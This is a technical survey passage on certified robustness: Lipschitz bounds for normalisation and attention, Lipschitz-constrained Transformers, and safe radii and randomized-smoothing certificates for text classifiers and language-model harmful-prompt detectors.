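Nearly all Transformers rescale their token vectors repeatedly. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{norm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta .$$

Training sets the vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$, $\odot$ denotes coordinatewise multiplication, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $\gamma$ is all ones and $\beta$ is zero, the result has length at most $\sqrt d$, which is about 27.7 for $d = 768$. An attention layer that follows a normalisation therefore receives tokens of limited size for any input, so the bounds with a finite $R$ apply.

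The slope of the normalisation itself, however, is at most $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}$ in the 2-norm, with the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$. This bound is about 1 for a token whose coordinates have standard deviation $\sigma = 1$. For a token whose coordinates are nearly equal, it approaches $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is about 316 for the common setting $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. Kim and colleagues prove a bound for the infinity-norm that also grows as $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, no finite bound exists.

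A Transformer that normalises before every attention and feed-forward block, with $\varepsilon > 0$, therefore has a finite global Lipschitz constant, even though attention alone does not. But multiplying the constants of the parts gives a bound too large to be useful. With 100 tokens, 768 coordinates and matrix norms of 1, the formula of Castin and colleagues gives about 26,600 for one attention head. Multiplying by 316 for the normalisation gives 8.4 million per layer, and twelve layers give about $10^{83}$, before counting the feed-forward blocks.

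### Attention without the dot product

Kim and colleagues define L2 attention, which replaces the dot product in the scores with a negative squared distance. In the example with the tokens 0, $s$ and $-s$, the weights of the two distant tokens shrink in proportion to $e^{-s^2}$, so these tokens hardly affect the token at zero. L2 attention has a finite global Lipschitz constant if the same matrix produces the queries and the keys. The proved upper bound on this constant grows roughly as $\log n$ in the infinity-norm and as $\sqrt n \log n$ in the 2-norm.

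The change had little effect on accuracy in a small task, predicting the next character in the Penn Treebank collection of texts. With a fixed learning rate, the best test loss was 1.017 for ordinary attention and 1.008 for L2 attention (lower is better). Dividing each L2 attention layer by its bound, which makes its Lipschitz constant at most 1, gave a loss of 1.029 and required 16 layers instead of 8 or 12. Ordinary attention failed to train with more than ten layers at this learning rate, while both L2 versions trained with 18.

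*LipsFormer* (2023) bases the attention score on the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It also multiplies each block's output by a small factor before adding it to the block's input. If the factor is one divided by the number of blocks, the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most $e^\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the largest constant of any block. For a fixed $\kappa$, this bound does not grow with depth, but $\kappa$ itself can still grow because LipsFormer does not constrain the weight matrices during training.

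### Transformers trained under a proved bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, constrain the weights throughout training. They measure a change to the input by its largest effect on any token, where the size of a token is the root mean square (RMS) of its coordinates. Their method has five parts:

1. **Residual connections.** Instead of $x + \text{block}(x)$, a layer computes $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha\,\text{block}(x)$, where $\alpha$ is one divided by the number of residual connections. Ordinary addition can double the bound even if the block has constant 1, which over 24 blocks gives a factor of 17 million. A weighted average of two functions with constant 1 again has constant 1.
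2. **Attention.** The scores are dot products divided by the number of coordinates $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$, and the result is divided by 3. The attention block then has constant at most 1 if its inputs and weight matrices have size at most 1.
3. **Other components.** The network has no layer normalisation, and its activation function is the GELU divided by 1.1289.
4. **Weights.** After every training step, the program reduces any weight matrix whose norm exceeds a limit $\sigma_{\max}$. It either scales down the whole matrix or lowers mainly the directions that stretch too much. Their optimiser, Muon, changes a matrix by a known maximum amount per step, which makes the limit easier to enforce.
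5. **Calculation.** From the weight norms, the program bounds the size of the tokens at each layer and then the constant $L_{\text{block}}$ of each block. Every residual connection multiplies the total by $1 - \alpha + \alpha L_{\text{block}}$.

They trained models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text. Accuracy is the share of tokens predicted correctly:

| Model | Proved bound | Accuracy |
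|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_{\max} = 1$ | 10 | 21.2% |
| $\sigma_{\max} = 8$, strict cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% |
| $\sigma_{\max} = 8$, gradual cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| $\sigma_{\max} = 8$, whole matrix scaled | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| $\sigma_{\max} = 16$, four times the training text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary Transformer, no constraint | none | 39.4% |

With a bound of $10^{264}$, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of $10^{-263}$, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. The model probably behaves much better than this bound suggests. On one batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary Transformer. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case, but results on a batch of ordinary text cannot prove that the Lipschitz constant is smaller.

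Even the bound of 10 is weak for certification, because it limits only the RMS change over all the output scores. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, as in GPT-2, the gap between two individual scores could still change by $10\sqrt{2 \cdot 50{,}000} \approx 3{,}200$ times the RMS change in the input. A margin of 1 would therefore certify an RMS change of only 0.0003, in embeddings whose RMS is at most 1. The published bounds may also be slightly too low, because the printed formula for the feed-forward block divides by 1.1289 although the rescaled GELU already accounts for this factor. Correcting the formula would raise the total by at most 13% per feed-forward block, which makes no practical difference to a bound of $10^{264}$ but matters for a model described as having a constant below 10.

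Small models did better. A Transformer with about two million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a proven Lipschitz bound below 2. Its validation loss was 1.29, against 1.47 for a larger public baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. Their best validation loss, 1.20, came with a bound of about 6. They measured the robustness benefit in an image classifier without attention. Of two networks with 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the one with a bound of 15.2 withstood attacks better than the one with a bound of 7,619.

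Nobody appears to have certified a Transformer with attention at a useful radius through its Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of none certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz Transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification. Some designers have dropped attention instead. LipShiFT, which Yudin and colleagues mention, replaces it with image shifts, an approach similar to LipNeXt's.

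## Safe radii for text

Most of the radii discussed so far are distances between vectors, but someone who edits a text changes words or characters. Almost every point in an embedding space corresponds to no word, so a small step away from the vector for "good" usually leads to a meaningless point, whereas a small change to an image's pixels produces another image. A certified radius around an embedded review therefore does not by itself show which words are safe to replace.

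### The radius for chosen words

La Malfa and colleagues adapt the definition to word substitutions. A text of $m$ words becomes $m$ vectors with $d$ coordinates each, and they scale every coordinate to lie between 0 and 1. They then choose a set $I$ of positions whose words may change and keep all other words fixed:

$$B_I(x, \varepsilon) = \{\, x' : \|x'_I - x_I\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and } x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \notin I \,\}.$$

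The maximal safe radius is defined as before, with this set in place of the full ball. If only one word may change, the permitted region has diameter $\sqrt d$ in the 2-norm, which is 7.07 for 50 coordinates. The normalised radius is the safe radius divided by this diameter. If it is above 1, every substitution at the chosen positions is safe, even an ungrammatical one. If it is smaller, only replacements whose vectors lie within the safe radius are guaranteed to be safe. For example, a normalised radius of 0.1 corresponds to a distance of 0.71, so replacing "strange" with "odd" is safe if their vectors are 0.5 apart, but a replacement at distance 0.9 may or may not be safe.

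### Bounds for convolutional and recurrent networks

La Malfa and colleagues trained more than 20 text classifiers, some of them convolutional networks with three layers and others LSTMs with 256 hidden units per gate. They used four datasets. IMDB contains film reviews, cut to 100 words, SST contains film reviews of up to 25 words, and AG News and NEWS contain news items on four and seven topics. The classifiers used three types of word embedding. The Keras embedding, named after the software, was trained together with the classifier and mainly captures whether a word is positive or negative. GloVe and GloVeTwitter were trained beforehand, based on which words occur together.

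To compute the lower bounds, La Malfa and colleagues fixed the vectors of all words outside $I$ and let only the vectors of words in $I$ vary. They used two existing programs, CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for LSTMs. Both apply linear bounding, as Fast-Lin does. An LSTM multiplies values by gates, so POPQORN bounds each of these products above and below by a plane.

The upper bounds come from Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs:

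1. The root of the tree is the original text. Each branch chooses a word to replace, and each further level replaces one more word.
2. The program selects the most promising vertex. Its score increases with the largest drop in the classifier's confidence found there and decreases with the number of earlier visits.
3. It adds a branch for each remaining word and tries 1,000 replacements, taken from the words nearest to the original.
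4. It records every replacement that changes the class and updates the scores back up to the root.
5. A filter removes replacements that do not fit grammatically, judging by their part of speech.

The distance from the original word to the closest successful replacement is an upper bound on the radius for that word.

For some IMDB reviews and small Keras embeddings, the lower bound exceeded the diameter. This proves that replacing the word in question with any other word leaves the class unchanged. The average lower bounds fell steeply as the embedding grew:

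| Coordinates per word (Keras) | SST: normalised lower bound | SST: accuracy | IMDB: normalised lower bound | IMDB: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.278 | 75.0% | 0.61 | 78.9% |
| 10 | 0.141 | 75.6% | 0.67 | 78.8% |
| 25 | 0.023 | 75.7% | 0.25 | 78.0% |
| 50 | 0.004 | 81.1% | 0.06 | 78.0% |
| 100 | 0.002 | 81.8% | 0.03 | 77.8% |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that larger embeddings make classifiers less robust and say that their tree search confirms this, but the search results do not clearly support it. In the only direct comparison, on NEWS, the share of texts with a successful single-word replacement fell when the embeddings grew from 50 to 100 coordinates, from 96.5% to 89.7% with GloVe and from 90.9% to 89.7% with GloVeTwitter. Part of the fall in the lower bounds may therefore come from a looser relaxation.

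These are the results for single-word substitutions with 50 coordinates, with all distances divided by the diameter:

| Dataset and embedding | Average lower bound | Texts with a successful replacement | Words with one | Average distance of the closest successful replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Keras | 0.055 | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.058 |
| IMDB, GloVe | 0.018 | 39.7% | 5.1% | 0.055 |
| SST, Keras | 0.004 | 52.2% | 19.9% | 0.063 |
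| SST, GloVe | 0.007 | 81.1% | 37.4% | 0.054 |
| NEWS, GloVe | 0.001 | 96.5% | 34.0% | 0.057 |

The last column covers only words for which the search succeeded, while the lower bounds are averages over all measured words. La Malfa and colleagues also report average upper bounds between 0.65 and 0.99, but these assign a full diameter to every word without a successful replacement. A failed search establishes no upper bound, so those averages mostly reflect how often the search failed.

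Long reviews were harder to attack than short texts, probably because more words contribute to the decision. Allowing four substitutions instead of one raised the share of successfully attacked texts from 81% to 98% for SST with GloVe embeddings, and from 6% to 18% for IMDB with Keras embeddings.

POPQORN gave smaller bounds for words at the start of a text than for later ones, while CNN-Cert's bounds showed no such pattern. La Malfa and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM, in which an early word affects every later state. The bounds alone cannot confirm this explanation, because POPQORN's errors also accumulate from step to step, which would lower the bounds for early words even if their true radii were no smaller.

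They also tested counter-fitting, which moves the vectors of synonyms closer together and those of antonyms further apart. On AG News, it doubled the average infinity-norm bound for the smallest Keras embedding, from 0.072 to 0.145, but lowered the bound for GloVeTwitter with 50 coordinates from 0.050 to 0.033.

### Why the bounds stay apart

Suppose an embedding has one coordinate, with "awful" at 0.1, "fine" at 0.5 and "superb" at 0.9, and a classifier calls a one-word review positive if its value is above 0.4. The maximal safe radius of "fine" is 0.1, because the class changes at 0.4. But the nearest word with a different class is "awful", at a distance of 0.4. A perfect verifier would therefore return a lower bound of 0.1, and a perfect search over words would return an upper bound of 0.4. If the verifier uses a relaxation that gives a lower bound of only 0.02, the gap grows from 0.3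 to 0.38.

A complete verifier can remove the part of the gap caused by the relaxation, but not the part caused by points that correspond to no word, because the definition of the radius includes those points. The gap also widens if the search fails to find the nearest harmful word.

For a single substitution, one could avoid the problem by trying every word in the vocabulary at every position. With a text of 25 words and GloVe's vocabulary of about 400,000, this takes about 10 million evaluations, which is feasible for a small network. Two simultaneous substitutions require about $5 \times 10^{13}$.

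### Variation that no radius in embedding space covers

A year later, two members of the same group criticised this approach to robustness in *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021). They call a classifier continuously robust if it gives every point in a ball around the embedded text the same class, and discretely robust if it does so for every point in the ball that is a sequence of real words. Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, because the word sequences are among the points in the ball. The converse fails in the example above, where every word within 0.3 of "fine" is safe but the ball of radius 0.3 also contains points of another class. A small region where the class changes can therefore limit the certified radius even if it contains no words.

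Their other objections apply to both kinds of robustness. Replacing words one by one can turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice" but never into "an enjoyable thriller". Some replacements also change the correct answer. Embeddings trained on context often place "good" and "bad" close together, because the two words occur in similar sentences. A classifier that correctly labels two reviews differing only in these words must therefore have a small safe radius at both. La Malfa and colleagues' own search had changed a review's predicted label from positive to negative by replacing "many" with "worst", which may well change what the review means.

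La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested whether training for robustness in embedding space helps with language. They used interval bound propagation, which tracks lower and upper bounds for every value in the network. It is faster than linear bounding but gives looser bounds. The test sentences came from templates such as "This thriller movie is not very boring", which counts as positive.

Ordinary networks with about 40,000 parameters were about 90% accurate on SST-2, the two-class version of SST, but only 40% to 48% accurate on the negated sentences, where guessing would give about 50%. Robust training raised the convolutional networks' accuracy from 38% to between 47% and 50%, and hardly changed that of the fully connected networks. On sentences with mixed sentiment, it lowered the fully connected networks' accuracy from 47% to below 30%. BERT, which was trained on far more text, reached 79% on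 negation without robust training.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose measuring semantic robustness, where accuracy on texts generated by a linguistic rule stays close to ordinary accuracy. The rules can involve negation and sarcasm, which often change the correct class. Their measurements are averages over test sentences, so they give no guarantee for untested sentences.

### Counting substituted words

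Measuring distance in words excludes the points without meaning. The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which their words differ. *TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023) computes the maximal safe radius in this distance, allowing each word to be replaced only from a set of its synonyms. A radius of 3 means that the smallest number of substitutions that can change the class is three.

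Their program tries every single substitution, then every pair, and so on. If no combination of $p$ substitutions changes the class, this proves that $p$ substitutions are safe. Meanwhile, the program looks for an upper bound by adding promising substitutions until the class changes, then restoring the original words where their replacements were not needed. A user can stop at any time and keep the current bounds. But the number of texts to check grows quickly with $p$. With 20 replaceable words and 10 synonyms for each, there are 200 single substitutions, 19,000 pairs and 1.14 million triples.

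For BERT on AG News, the upper bounds averaged 3.67 words after the first round, compared with 5.96 for the best of six attack programs. In another test with BERT, pairs of words were enough to determine the exact radius for more than 850 of about 900 correctly classified sentences. A radius found this early is at most 3, so the classifier is not very robust on those sentences. Sun and Ruan limited the length of the sentences and the number of synonyms, and the guarantee covers only words in the synonym sets.

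### Regions built from rephrased sentences

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, keep the embedding space but replace the ball. They start from a trade-off. Small balls are easy to verify but often contain no sentence other than the original, while larger balls contain more sentences but rarely pass verification. Their alternative works as follows:

1. Generate variations of a sentence, from typing errors to full rephrasings by a language model.
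2. Convert each whole sentence into a single vector with a Transformer.
3. Enclose these vectors in a box, rotated to fit them closely.
4. Train a small classifier to give the same answer throughout such boxes, and verify it there.

Rotation can make the box much smaller. For the points (0, 0), (1, 1.1) and (2, 2), a box parallel to the axes has area 4, while one turned by 45 degrees has area 0.2. Casadio and colleagues found that the boxes passed verification more often than balls and contained more unseen variations. The improvement came partly from their size and partly from their shape.

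The proof covers the classifier, which has about 10,000 parameters, but not the Transformer that produces the vectors. A new rephrasing is safe only if its vector falls inside a verified box, and nothing guarantees that it will. A box can also contain sentences that should be classified differently. For example, a chatbot should answer "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" by disclosing that it is a machine. A language model rephrased this question as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human.

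### A Lipschitz constant for edit distance

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. It covers typing errors, but insertions and deletions can change the length of the text, so a ball in a fixed vector space cannot represent the set of texts within a given distance. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) derives a Lipschitz constant for this distance. Its method, LipsLev, divides the gap between two class scores by this constant and rounds down to a whole number of edits.

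The classifier turns each character into a vector, applies convolutions and ReLUs, adds up the results over all positions and computes the scores with a linear layer. To multiply the constants of the layers, LipsLev needs a distance between sequences of vectors. It uses the ERP distance, which aligns two sequences as cheaply as possible. Replacing $a$ with $b$ costs $\|a - b\|_p$, and inserting or deleting $a$ costs $\|a\|_p$. The constant for classes $y$ and $j$ is

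$$G = \|w_y - w_j\|_r \cdot \prod_i M(K^{(i)}) \cdot M(E),$$

where the $r$-norm is the dual of the $p$-norm. $M(E)$ is the largest norm of any character's vector or of the difference between two of them. $M(K)$ adds up the norms of a convolution's matrices, one for each position in its window. During training, LipsLev divides the output of each layer by that layer's constant, which keeps the total at most 1.

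The table shows one network per dataset, in percent. Verified accuracy is the certified accuracy that LipsLev achieves:

| Dataset ($p$) | Accuracy | Exact robust accuracy, distance 1 | Verified, distance 1 | Accuracy under attack, distance 2 | Verified, distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (2) | 74.80 | 62.07 | 38.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 (1) | 69.69 | 45.22 | 18.69 | 26.11 | 1.83 |
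| IMDB (∞) | 74.57 | 67.43 | 31.37 | 59.77 | 5.90 |
| Fake-News (1) | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 79.33 | 75.33 |

The exact values come from trying every text within one edit. On AG-News this took 29 seconds per text, while LipsLev took a hundredth of a second. LipsLev gains this speed at the expense of accuracy. In a separate comparison on SST-2, ordinary training gave 89.0% accuracy but no verified texts. Training with a Lipschitz constant of 1 gave 62.8% accuracy, with 7.3% of all texts both classified correctly and verified. Always choosing the more common class would give 55.7% accuracy.

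The bound also contains an error, since its formula for $G$ holds for replacements but not for insertions and deletions. An inserted character shifts all later ones and so changes which characters share a window. For example, let "a" have the value 0 and "b" the value 1, and let a convolution six characters wide subtract the last value in its window from the first. Then $M(K) = 2$ and $M(E) = 1$, so by the bound one edit changes the sum of the ReLU outputs by at most 2. But inserting a "b" in the middle of "ababaababa" raises that sum from 2 to 5.

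For one convolution with a window of $q$ characters, multiplying the constant by $(q+1)/2$ corrects the bound. This follows from pairing each window that spans the insertion with a window of the original text and adding up the differences. The AG-News networks have one convolution with $q = 10$, so a certificate for one edit of any kind needs 5.5 times the original margin. Only 13.93% of the texts have even twice the original margin. The exact results at distance 1 are unaffected. The verified accuracies hold if the edits are replacements, but those at distance 2 are unproved for insertions and deletions.

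Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles to extending the method to current language models. Attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. A tokeniser merges characters into tokens before they reach the network, so changing one character can change several tokens. Transformers that take characters as input instead of tokens do poorly at classifying texts.

### Certified radii for language models

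In the survey by Casadio and colleagues, the largest text Transformers with deterministic certificates have about a million parameters. Randomized smoothing has reached models about a thousand times larger, because it needs only the model's answers.

Smoothing can be applied to text by masking. A program makes many copies of the text, hiding each token with probability $\beta$, and a model classifies each copy. Suppose the correct class wins a share $p$ of the votes. If an attacker replaces $d$ tokens, all of them are hidden with probability $\beta^d$, and the masked copy is then the same as it would have been without the attack. The correct class keeps at least $p - (1 - \beta^d)$ of the votes. With $p = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.9$, it keeps a majority for up to five substitutions. With $\beta = 0.5$, the bound does not guarantee a majority after even one. A useful radius thus requires a model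 that still recognises the class when most of the text is hidden.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) calculate a tighter bound in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. Among all classifiers that would give the observed share of votes, they find the one that would lose the most votes after the attacker's change. This is a knapsack problem, and its solution is the classifier whose votes come from the noisy copies that become rarest after the change.

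They applied the method to language models that judge whether a prompt is harmful, with random tokens as the noise. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 substituted tokens. A detector based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41 when the attacker could change only a padded region set aside for a suffix. Because the models and attackers both differ, these figures do not show which model is more robust. Both radii apply only to the smoothed detector's verdict, not to a chatbot's reply, and neither covers a complete rewording of the request.

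*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) expresses the radius as the percentage of tokens that can change while the prediction stays correct with, for example, 95% confidence. Its method defends against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. Depending on the dataset, its largest radius was 12% to 20% higher than that of TextGuard, an earlier certified defence.

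The certificate of Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, depends on stronger assumptions. A language model first shortens the text to its most informative words. The program then replaces a random selection of these with synonyms, keeps the largest group of copies with similar meaning, and takes a vote. If $s$ of the $n$ remaining words stay unchanged in each copy, the certified radius is the largest $t$ for which the gap between the top two vote shares exceeds

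$$2\gamma\left(1 - \binom{n-t}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}\right).$$

The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, represents how reliably the synonyms preserve the meaning. With 20 words, 4 of them unchanged, and a gap of 0.98, the radius is 2 words for $\gamma = 1$ and 11 words for $\gamma = 0.5$, so the guarantee depends on the evidence for $\gamma$. Even $\gamma = 1$ can be unsafe, because the synonyms depend on the word they replace. If an attacker has changed that word, the copies can differ even where the program replaces it. The radius counts changes to the shortened text, so it does not cover an edit to the full text that alters which words the language model keeps.
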